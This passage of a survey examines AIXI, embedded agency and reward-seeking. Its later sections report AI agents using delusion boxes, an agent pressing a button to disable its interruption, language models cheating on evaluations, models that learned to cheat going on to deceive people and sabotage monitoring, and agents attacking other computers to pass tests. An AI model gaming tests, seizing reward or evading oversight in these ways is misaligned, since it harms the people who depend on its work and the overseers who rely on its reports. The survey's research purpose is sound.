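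Like the environments it acts in, the optimal policy is thus computable with the oracle's help. Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns rough answers to the first few questions, runs the programs for a few steps to check for contradictions, and then adds more questions and more precision. If it gets stuck, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Reflective AIXI can therefore be limit-computable, whereas Leike and Hutter showed that exact AIXI is not.

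### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If each player tried to simulate the other, neither simulation would ever finish.

Suppose instead that both know each other's programs and use the same reflective oracle. If the first player showed heads with probability 0.6, the second would do best to show tails every time. The first player would then do best to show tails too, which contradicts the 0.6. Every probability except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. At 1/2, the opponent does equally well with heads or tails, so the oracle can answer at random, and these answers produce the probability of 1/2.

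Players who have to learn the game may never get this far. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but under their priors any change is very likely to lead to zero reward forever. Suppose each player thinks a change leads to permanent loss with probability $d$, and otherwise to a win in every round. Then the first keeps its strategy if $d$ is above 1/3, and the second if $d$ is above 2/3. When both keep their strategies, neither finds out that its belief is wrong.

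Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws another. Leike and colleagues proved that, with probability tending to 1, such agents come as close as we like to best responses, even if they don't know at first that other players exist. But this exploration is dangerous near an anvil. An agent that gives 1% probability to environments where dropping the anvil is best has about a 1% chance of dropping it after each draw, even if it is 99% sure that the anvil is fatal.

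Players who know the game do not need Thompson sampling. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, considered repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player starts with a prior over all strategies that a program with the oracle can compute, and always maximizes expected reward. They proved that the players' behaviour approaches that of a near-equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, players who care mainly about the next round both end up showing heads about half the time.

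This is surprising because an agent that maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize, and will do so only if two actions have exactly the same value. The oracle can make the values equal because each player's beliefs include programs that never produce an output, and the oracle determines how to divide the missing probability of those programs.

The proof requires all players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

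### Self-AIXI and its two sets of beliefs

Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following. After a history $h$, it takes the action

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha),$$

where $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and $\zeta$ chooses every later action. AIXI searches through whole plans, but Self-AIXI improves only its next action and predicts the rest.

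Such an agent can still come to behave as if it planned far ahead. At first, $\zeta$ may predict almost random actions, and the agent does slightly better than random. These better actions enter its record, so $\zeta$ learns to predict them, and the agent then improves on them. Catt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

Self-AIXI may avoid a good option because it does not trust itself to act well afterward, and so never learn what it would have done. It must trust itself more when several later choices have to go right. Suppose staying outside a maze is worth 0.5, making two correct turns inside is worth 1, and making a wrong turn is worth 0. Self-AIXI enters only if it expects to make each turn correctly with a probability above about 0.71.

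The convergence proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle. The proof also needs a technical condition on behaviour after histories the agent wouldn't produce. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any combination of policy and environment classes meets this condition.

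Self-AIXI also updates the two mixtures separately. Actions change only the agent's beliefs about its policy, and percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. If the agent sees an anvil crush an identical machine, it updates $\xi$ and so learns something about anvils, but the weights in $\zeta$ stay the same.

### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Joint AIXI has a single universal prior over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each of its hypotheses has to predict what the agent does as well as what it sees. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, using the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter studied this direct approach because researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

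In their very simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the percept, which is also the reward, is a copy of that output. AIXI learns this quickly, but joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn it if an adversary chooses the actions. For some action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts tends to 0, whereas the probability AIXI gives it stays above a fixed positive number. No program can generate such an action sequence, because the universal prior learns to predict every computable sequence.

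The difference lies in what happens to the hypothesis that the percept copies the action. For AIXI, actions are inputs that no hypothesis has to explain, so this hypothesis keeps its weight. In joint AIXI, it loses weight whenever it fails to predict an action. Suppose the adversary's first 30 actions follow a complicated rule, and consider three programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight after the 30th action |
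|---|---|---|
| Treats actions as coin tosses and copies them | 10 | $2^{-40}$ |
| Knows the rule for the actions, but stops before the 30th percept | 20 | $2^{-20}$ |
| Knows the rule and goes on copying | 22 | $2^{-22}$ |

With only these programs, joint AIXI gives the correct percept a probability of about 20%. The other 80% belongs to the program that stops. When the percept arrives, it rules this program out, but the adversary can then choose further actions that fit another program about to stop. AIXI would give the correct percept over 99.9%, because the first program would still have a weight of $2^{-10}$. (The table only illustrates the mechanism. Wyeth and Hutter derive their result from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.)

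Normalization excludes from the prediction any program that stops. In the table, it raises the probability of the correct percept to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in the class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. So the original predictor's trouble with the copying environment comes from missing probability, since wrong percepts end up with a negligible share. If we interpret missing probability as the chance of death, joint AIXI would repeatedly overestimate its risk of dying in a world that only echoes its output.

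Whether the result extends to environments with randomness is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. Even in deterministic environments, the theorem guarantees only that the predictions eventually become accurate, whereas AIXI's total error is bounded.

When joint AIXI runs on its own, it chooses its actions itself, rather than having an adversary choose them. Nobody has proved that it would settle on always choosing 1 in the copying environment, though if it did, its history would be a string of ones, which is very easy to predict. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the usual guarantee for computable sequences doesn't apply, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

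They also describe a compromise that keeps the joint programs but weights each one only by how well it has predicted the percepts, given the actions. The probability this mixture assigns to the percepts is never more than a constant factor below the probability AIXI assigns, so it learns the copying environment no matter who chooses the actions.

### Agents that predict a universe containing themselves

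*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) uses the same joint form of prediction but ensures that the agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses. The hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts together. The paper builds suitable hypothesis classes with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

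When the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the truth. The true universe depends on the agent's prior, because a different prior would lead the agent to act differently.

These agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world, including other agents. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. An agent thinks there is a probability $c$ that its opponent is an exact copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates half the time. Then cooperating is worth

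$$2c + (1-c) = 1 + c,$$

and defecting is worth $c + 2(1-c) = 2 - c$. The agent cooperates if $c$ is above 1/2. A conventional agent holds the opponent's choice fixed, so defecting always gives it 1 more.

The universal prior gives such similarities more weight. If a player's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two unrelated players with programs of that length takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. The agent may therefore expect others to resemble it before it meets them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about such connections.

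The paper defines two types of planner. The first looks for the best possible policy and ignores its predictions of its own actions. The second plans $k$ steps ahead and predicts what it will do after that. As it learns to predict its own $k$-step plans, its estimate of the value after step $k$ comes to include $k$ more steps of planning, so it effectively looks further and further ahead.

### What becomes of the three puzzles

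| Agent | Can it consider a machine that computes its policy? | What it assumes about its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | It will choose the best ones |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes | It will act as its record suggests |
| Joint AIXI | No | It will choose the best ones |
| First planner over universes | Yes | It will choose the best ones |
| Second planner over universes | Yes | It will choose the best ones for $k$ steps, then act as predicted |

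Reflective AIXI can consider such a machine, but this does not solve the anvil problem. It can consider a simulation of its laboratory in which a processor computes its policy and moves the robot's arm, so that an anvil that crushes the processor stops the arm. But reflective AIXI's choice makes no difference in that simulation, so the hypothesis gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. To learn caution, it still needs the separate rule that ordinary AIXI needed in the mirror example.

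It helps more if the agent predicts universes in which one set of physical laws produces both its actions and its percepts. A hypothesis that anvils crush every machine except the agent's own then needs an extra clause, which makes it less probable a priori. The agent can therefore learn from seeing other machines destroyed that its own could be destroyed too, which Bensinger thought AIXI could not do.

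However, the agent can fail to apply this lesson when it plans. Suppose it has 100 steps left and a job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It thinks there is a 10% chance that dropping the anvil is harmless and leads to a reward of 1 for each of the remaining 99 steps. Otherwise, the anvil ruins its computer, which then outputs blank commands and earns nothing. Neither the decision to drop the anvil nor the next percept reveals which is true. The first planner considers dropping the anvil and then working. A ruined computer would never output the command to work, so updating on that command makes the planner certain that the computer is intact. It values the plan at 99 and drops the anvil. With $k = 1$, the second planner predicts its later commands instead of choosing them, so it values dropping the anvil at about 10 and keeps its job.

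Joint AIXI updates on planned actions as the first planner does, so it can make the same mistake. Self-AIXI avoids this mistake because it doesn't plan its later actions, but it needs evidence from its own record that anvils would change its behaviour.

The most important factor in self-modification, too, is whether the agent predicts its later actions. An agent that does can act like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent if it correctly predicts what the rewritten program will do. Agents that don't predict their own actions make the ignorant agent's mistake unless their environment models include the harm from a bad rewrite. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they think it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat improvements to itself.

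None of these changes removes the incentive to use a delusion box. All the agents in the table still maximize the reward inside the percept, and no universe scores higher by that measure than one in which the box always shows a reward of 1. A more accurate self-model may make the box more attractive, because the agent can predict that it will keep the box switched on.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, changes the utility function as well, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it a more extreme departure from AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, and the agent judges its options by the worst case in a set of probability distributions. The theory specifies which programs a given world is running, including the agent's own, so the agent needs no privileged position outside the world. Utility depends on which programs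 run and what they output, rather than on percepts, so a faked percept has no value in itself. Kosoy's original version awkwardly restricts the utility function so that running an additional program can never make the world worse, even if that program simulates someone suffering.

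## Is AIXI a standard of optimality or a design?

A defender of AIXI can deny that the three puzzles call for a new agent. On this view, AIXI defines the best possible behaviour for an agent that interacts with an unknown computable environment. If an anvil crushes a chip running an approximation of AIXI, the defender can blame the chip rather than the definition.

Hutter made most of this defence in 2012. He called AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, and a gold standard that practical programs should aim for. He called it optimal partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He also said that a variant of AIXI eventually earns as much reward as an agent that knew its environment from the start.

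Hutter also imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. It would need a teacher at first, as young animals need parents, because otherwise it would run out of battery. It would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect the maximum reward forever after death, and probably not if it expected the minimum. He left open whether such a robot could learn to preserve itself or whether designers would have to build in self-preservation. Hutter therefore treated the anvil problem as a question about how the agent is taught, whereas Bensinger sees it as a fault in AIXI's definition.

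Wyeth defends AIXI as a starting point for research. In the introduction to his series of posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes that researchers state AIXI's alleged limitations rigorously within the theory. He expects that many of them can be repaired within the theory or do not arise in practice. The 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter began when Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none.

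### The choice of universal machine

AIXI's prior depends on program length, which depends on the universal machine that runs the program. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors, because wrong hypotheses lose weight whenever they mispredict, and data keep arriving whatever the predictor does.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such protection against a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior leads it to expect a bad result from an action, it may never take that action and so never discover that the expectation was wrong.

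They start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever". They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior. When we rescale the weights to add up to 1, the threat $\nu$ has $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

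Suppose AIXI has learned that the left lever gives 0.1 per step, while the right lever would in fact give 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure of the threat. It expects 0.1 per step from the left lever, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions about it. It expects at most 0.0099 per step from the right lever, so it pulls left. Because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predicted the same percept, this pull gives AIXI no evidence about the threat. After a million pulls it is still 99% sure, and it would try the right lever only if the reward it expected from the left lever fell to about 0.01 per step.

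Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The table's last column gives their bound on how many extra bits a program for the original machine needs on the dogmatic one.

| $\varepsilon$ | Belief in the threat | Most that AIXI expects from the right lever | Extra bits per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 10 |

Allowing only machines that can run each other's programs with a few extra bits would not exclude the dogmatic machine if its policy is simple. The dogmatic machine adds only a few bits to each program, and a simple policy makes its description on the original machine short too. The restriction would exclude another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the indifference prior, for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Its machine uses the first bits of each program, one for each step of the agent's life, as a key that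 decides which actions to swap before passing them to the rest of the program. All keys have equal weight, so AIXI assigns every action the same value. For a life of 100 steps, the key makes every program 100 bits longer.

The test also needs a reference machine, so it still involves an arbitrary choice. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another. The ranking required a stable distribution over machines, and he found that none exists.

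Whether AIXI would drop an anvil on its own hardware also depends on the universal machine that defines its prior. "Drop the anvil at step 10" is a computable policy, and for an agent with a fixed lifetime there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows it. Under another universal prior, AIXI never touches the anvil. This dependence counts equally against Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would destroy its hardware and Hutter's confidence that it would not. Both priors are contrived, though, and nobody has calculated what AIXI would do under a machine chosen without anvils in mind.

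### Best by its own weighting

Hutter's first reason for calling AIXI optimal was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose some rival policy beats, in this sense, the policy of always pulling left. At some point the rival must act differently, say by pulling right at step 5. There is a computable environment that repeats the first four percepts of that history, then gives 1 forever after a left pull at step 5 and 0 forever after a right pull. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't beat the original policy. The same argument works for any policy, even an incomputable one, because the environment needs to store only one of the policy's actions. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including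 AIXI and the policy of doing nothing.

The Legg–Hutter intelligence measure seems more demanding. It is the weighted average of expected rewards from which Orseau and Ring's space-time model started. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same universal machine as AIXI.

AIXI can do very badly on another machine. Suppose an examiner gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The remaining 0.1% goes to an ordinary universal mixture. AIXI then scores below 0.001, while a program that always outputs the other action scores above 0.999. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy can come as close as we like to the top score on a suitably chosen machine.

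So AIXI is the best agent by the weighting used to build it. A person who accepts a particular prior, and acts on the world only through outputs, can still do no better than AIXI with that prior. But in 2012 Hutter had counted it as an advantage that AIXI specifies the prior, which Bayesian statistics leaves open. His definition allowed any "reasonable" universal machine, and the 2015 results show how much depends on which machines count as reasonable. He and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence but may still serve as a gold standard.

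### When mistakes cannot be undone

Some guarantees hold even with a bad prior. AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy still converges to the true value, so in the lever example it correctly predicts a reward of 0.1 forever. It also succeeds at predicting sequences if it looks only one step ahead, because the threat of later punishment can't then influence it. With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, fewer than random guessing would.

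A stronger guarantee holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent observes the complete current state and can always get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all of this kind eventually does as well as possible, provided it looks further and further ahead. A dogmatic prior cannot trap this agent, because none of its hypotheses includes a permanent punishment. AIXI's class does include such hypotheses, so the guarantee does not apply to AIXI. For the same reason, the theorem that the variant eventually earns as much as a fully informed agent does not extend to the class of all computable environments.

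No agent could have such a guarantee there. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors without any clue. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the door it chooses locks behind it. Either choice is wrong in some computable world. A commenter who debated Soares used this point to defend AIXI, since it applies to every agent. When mistakes are irreversible, the most we can ask of an agent is that it does well according to some prior.

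A weaker criterion, asymptotic optimality, compares an agent's expected reward with the best it could achieve from its present situation. The strong version requires the difference to shrink to zero, and no agent can do this in every computable environment. The weak version requires only the average difference to shrink to zero. BayesExp meets this requirement, but AIXI does not.

However, an agent can meet this criterion simply by ruining itself. Suppose one agent keeps a job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and never discovers another that gives 0.9. It falls short by 0.4 per step forever, so it fails. A second agent drops an anvil on itself at the first step and receives 0 forever. It passes, because 0 is then the best it can still achieve. Leike and Hutter raise this problem for traps in general. They add that BayesExp has to explore even when it assigns a very high probability to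 the exploration being extremely harmful or dangerous. A proof that AIXI was asymptotically optimal would thus not show that it was safe near an anvil. Leike and Hutter leave open which criterion would be better.

### The critics' reply

Bensinger argues that AIXI's faults would remain even with unlimited computing power. If engineers found a portal to a universe with enough computing power to run AIXI exactly, he argues, it would still misjudge the destruction of its hardware and still value only its own input. He adds that the choice of ideal matters in practice because real methods often work to the extent that they resemble an ideal, so a flaw in the ideal can carry over into its approximations.

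The delusion box supports this reply better than the anvil problem does, because the agent there is already outside the world, so its failure can't be blamed on the hardware it runs on. AIXI is the wrong standard from the start for someone who wants parcels delivered and not just high numbers on a reward channel.

Soares granted that a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful, but he denied that research on general intelligence comes down to building better approximations of AIXI. An ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. No real heat engine is as efficient as the ideal engine of physics, for example, but reducing friction brings an engine closer to that limit. In Soares's thermometer game, by contrast, a robot that imitates AIXI more closely does worse.

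He also considered the reply that AIXI should serve only as a measure, for comparing an agent inside the world with an imaginary AIXI outside it. He answered that the Legg–Hutter measure itself assumes that agents are separate from their environments. An agent's score depends only on which action follows which history, so planning slowly doesn't lower a program's score.

### What a standard for embedded agents would need

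The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Soares never denied that AIXI captures a very general kind of problem-solving, and both he and Hutter accept that its theorems describe an agent outside its world. Hutter never presented AIXI as a program to run. Wyeth thinks critics exaggerate AIXI's philosophical problems, but he concedes that researchers don't really know how to define optimality for embedded agents.

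*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the subject, contrasts Alexei, who stands outside his world as AIXI does, with Emmy, who is part of hers. It uses AIXI as both a foil and an inspiration, because AIXI makes Alexei's situation easy to understand and no comparable theory exists for Emmy. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to start from AIXI, as Wyeth proposes, or from simpler models, as Soares preferred.

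A standard for embedded agents would have to score the physical program, including the time it takes, the heat it produces and the damage it suffers. AIXI does not do this in its usual role as the agent, but it could as the agent's designer. Soares agreed that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write a program for Rob that wins the precommitment game. The program is then the designer's action, and the world determines what happens to it afterwards. Since the program is computable, AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds in which the program runs, overheats or is hit by an anvil.

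This arrangement closely resembles Orseau and Ring's formula, in which the only real choice is the agent's initial bits. The probabilities they leave unspecified would come from the universal prior. But the choice of universal machine would matter more than before, because a designer that acts only once never receives a percept that could correct a bad prior.

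## What happens in agents that can be run

No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can run approximations of it in small simulated worlds. AI companies also now use rewards to train large language models. Experiments with these agents can show whether the three failures occur outside the theory.

### Small worlds built to show the failures

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. One demonstration uses a maze with a reward dispenser, like the one the knowledge-seekers explored, and adds a special tile. Once the agent steps on it, the agent's sensors replace every later reward with a number of about $10^{16}$. The agent searches for the dispenser as usual until the tile is within six steps, which is as far ahead as it plans. It then heads straight for the tile. Afterwards every action gives the same enormous reward, and the agent does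 nothing useful.

The size of the fake reward makes this result almost inevitable. The dispenser in the knowledge-seekers' maze gave an average reward of 75 per step, so the detour would be worthwhile even if the agent thought the tile had only about a one in a hundred trillion chance of working. The agent also turned towards the tile before stepping on it, so its model must already have allowed for the tile's effect. The demonstration confirms what a reward-seeker does with a delusion box it knows about, but it doesn't show how an agent would discover one.

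Aslanides also tested a dogmatic prior, under which the squares next to the agent's corner were probably traps that would give it a penalty of 5 per step forever, while the penalty for waiting was only 1. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of test worlds on grids of at most ten by ten squares. The agent receives a reward, and a hidden score measures how well it did what the designers wanted. In most of the worlds, the agent loses 1 point of reward for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

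The self-modification test is the whisky grid that Langlois and Everitt later used. Drinking the whisky gives the agent a reward of 5 but makes about nine in ten of its later moves random. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so drinking raises the total only if it delays the agent by fewer than five steps. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, drank the whisky. When the researchers replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, which learns from the moves the agent actually makes, the agent walked around the whisky.

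In the test closest to the delusion box, an agent waters tomatoes. It earns a reward for each tomato that looks watered, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

In a third world, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. Both algorithms learned the route, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. They could keep learning because every episode began with a working robot, whereas a robot with only one body would have stopped learning after its first mistake.

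Leike and colleagues point out that a better learner has a reason to avoid the whisky and the water, which reduce its reward, but no reason to stop using the bucket, which increases it.

Another world has a square that stops the agent half the time, and a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it, but only because a change to its code made it learn from the move that the interruption forced on it rather than the move it had chosen. Plain AIXI fails to notice an override for the same reason. This is a fault if the override comes from damage, but it is useful if the override is an off-switch.

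### The same worlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and gave them to four language models. The instructions described the available moves but not the goal or the rewards.

In the whisky world, the models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45, so they evidently reached the gold without much delay. But the maximum is approximate, and two models exceeded it, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether every model avoided the whisky.

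The tomato results were less reassuring:

| Model | Score for tomatoes that looked watered | Score for tomatoes that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first three models benefited from false observations. But the highest possible score for apparent watering was about 55, so none of them stayed under the bucket for long. They may not have understood what the bucket did, since nobody had told them. Good behaviour could be accidental too. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well for not resisting interruption because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

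Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the rewards. On the island, models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. An agent loses 50 if it wanders for 50 steps without finding the goal, but only 3 if it enters the water on its third step. Martin and colleagues' theorem about negative rewards predicts that an agent in this position will prefer an early death. But these models seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, since both end the episode. Training can therefore reinforce self-destruction in an agent that doesn't understand it. In one run, a model with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal instead.

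### Agents that edit their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that relies on tests instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. In each round, it selects some agents, has them modify their own code, and tests the new agents on programming tasks. Modifying an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at improving itself.

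Tests give a much weaker guarantee than proofs. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks, and a rewrite lowers its true success rate to 45%. On a test of 20 tasks, the worse agent would solve 11 or more about a quarter of the time. The archive limits the damage to the population's progress by keeping earlier agents available if one line of rewrites goes wrong, as the backup did for the single robot in the precommitment game.

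An agent with a high score also doesn't necessarily produce good successors. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot edit the process that manages the archive and chooses the parents. This process corresponds to the protected machinery in the older theory. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

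These systems show that programs can usefully rewrite their own code without a proof that each change will help. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would replace its goal, because the designers set the tests from outside. But an edit that exploited a flaw in those tests could survive because it would look like an improvement.

### Exploiting a test or seizing the signal

Researchers use "reward hacking" for two things. The first is exploiting a flawed measure of the task, as in a boat race from the gridworlds. The agent earns a reward of 3 each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it moves back and forth over one arrow without completing a lap. The designers chose a bad measure of racing, though the reward signal works correctly. The second is taking control of the reward signal, for example by changing the program that calculates the reward.

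Almost all the evidence from language models is of models exploiting tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw more and more such cheating in early and mid 2025. In February and March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on a set of software tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

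The software company Cursor had another model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. That model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. These figures come from different tasks and ways of counting, so they don't form a trend. Rogero also cites studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to produce cheating through reward training, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another.

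In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better, though Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works.

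Some agents have also interfered with the computers around them. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and OpenAI noticed only when this caused a system crash in early July 2026. This resembles the anvil problem in that the agents damaged machinery their developer relied on. But it is weak evidence about whether an agent would knowingly disable the process it runs on, because Rogero doesn't say that the crash stopped the agents' own computation or that they intended it.

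Later that month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The attack was far more serious than finding a loophole in a boat race, but attacking other computers to do well on a test is still different from taking control of the reward itself.

### Does training on reward produce a reward-seeker?

AIXI seeks reward by definition. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems generally won't. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He agreed that AIXI would wirehead, but knew of no trained system that becomes AIXI in the limit.

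Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, which are probably about rubbish and bins. Later, the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only strengthen its tendency to press the button, and it has no reason to want that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would also foresee that pressing the button could make it care less, so it would leave the button alone for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal.

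One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward during training. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, training cannot favour a robot that wants the reward over one that wants the rubbish in the bin. Cohen and colleagues start from a similar ambiguity but expect the agent to tamper with its reward, because their agent considers both possibilities and tests them. Turner expects the agent to follow the habits that training has already strengthened.

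Turner's argument is weaker if the agent discovers the button early. The tomato-watering agents found the bucket while exploring, and training then reinforced its use. Within their small world, they arguably meet his definition of a reward optimizer. Turner had recommended keeping the button away from an AI until it could predict the effects of pressing it.

The type of learning algorithm may also matter. In 2023, Turner added that his essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's opposing view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. The agent in Aslanides's maze supports gwern's view in the case of explicit planners, since it calculates which plan will bring the most reward.

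Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it knew anything about reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reward training begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously.

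Turner supports this with Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers gradually led a model towards opportunities to change its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that it had no strong tendency to tamper with its reward, but it doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward, because an agent can seek reward without tampering. He acknowledges that researchers cannot yet reliably test why a model chose an action.

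*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and cheat on purpose, rather than finding exploits by accident as earlier models did. TurnTrout thinks such a model is trying to pass the tests, not to obtain reward for its own sake.

The distinction can be hard to apply. Readers of Turner's later reply, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, discussed a model that was supposed to make a program faster but altered the timer instead. One reader thought this was close to seizing the reward. Another classed the timer as an input to the reward calculation, like a camera. On the second view, the model did something very similar to using a delusion box and left its reward function unchanged.

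An agent that will do anything to pass a test can be dangerous even if it has no interest in the number that training assigns for passing. The difference between this agent and one that wants the number itself matters more for prevention. Better tests could remove the first agent's opportunities to cheat, but the second might attack the computer that stores the number, however good the tests are.

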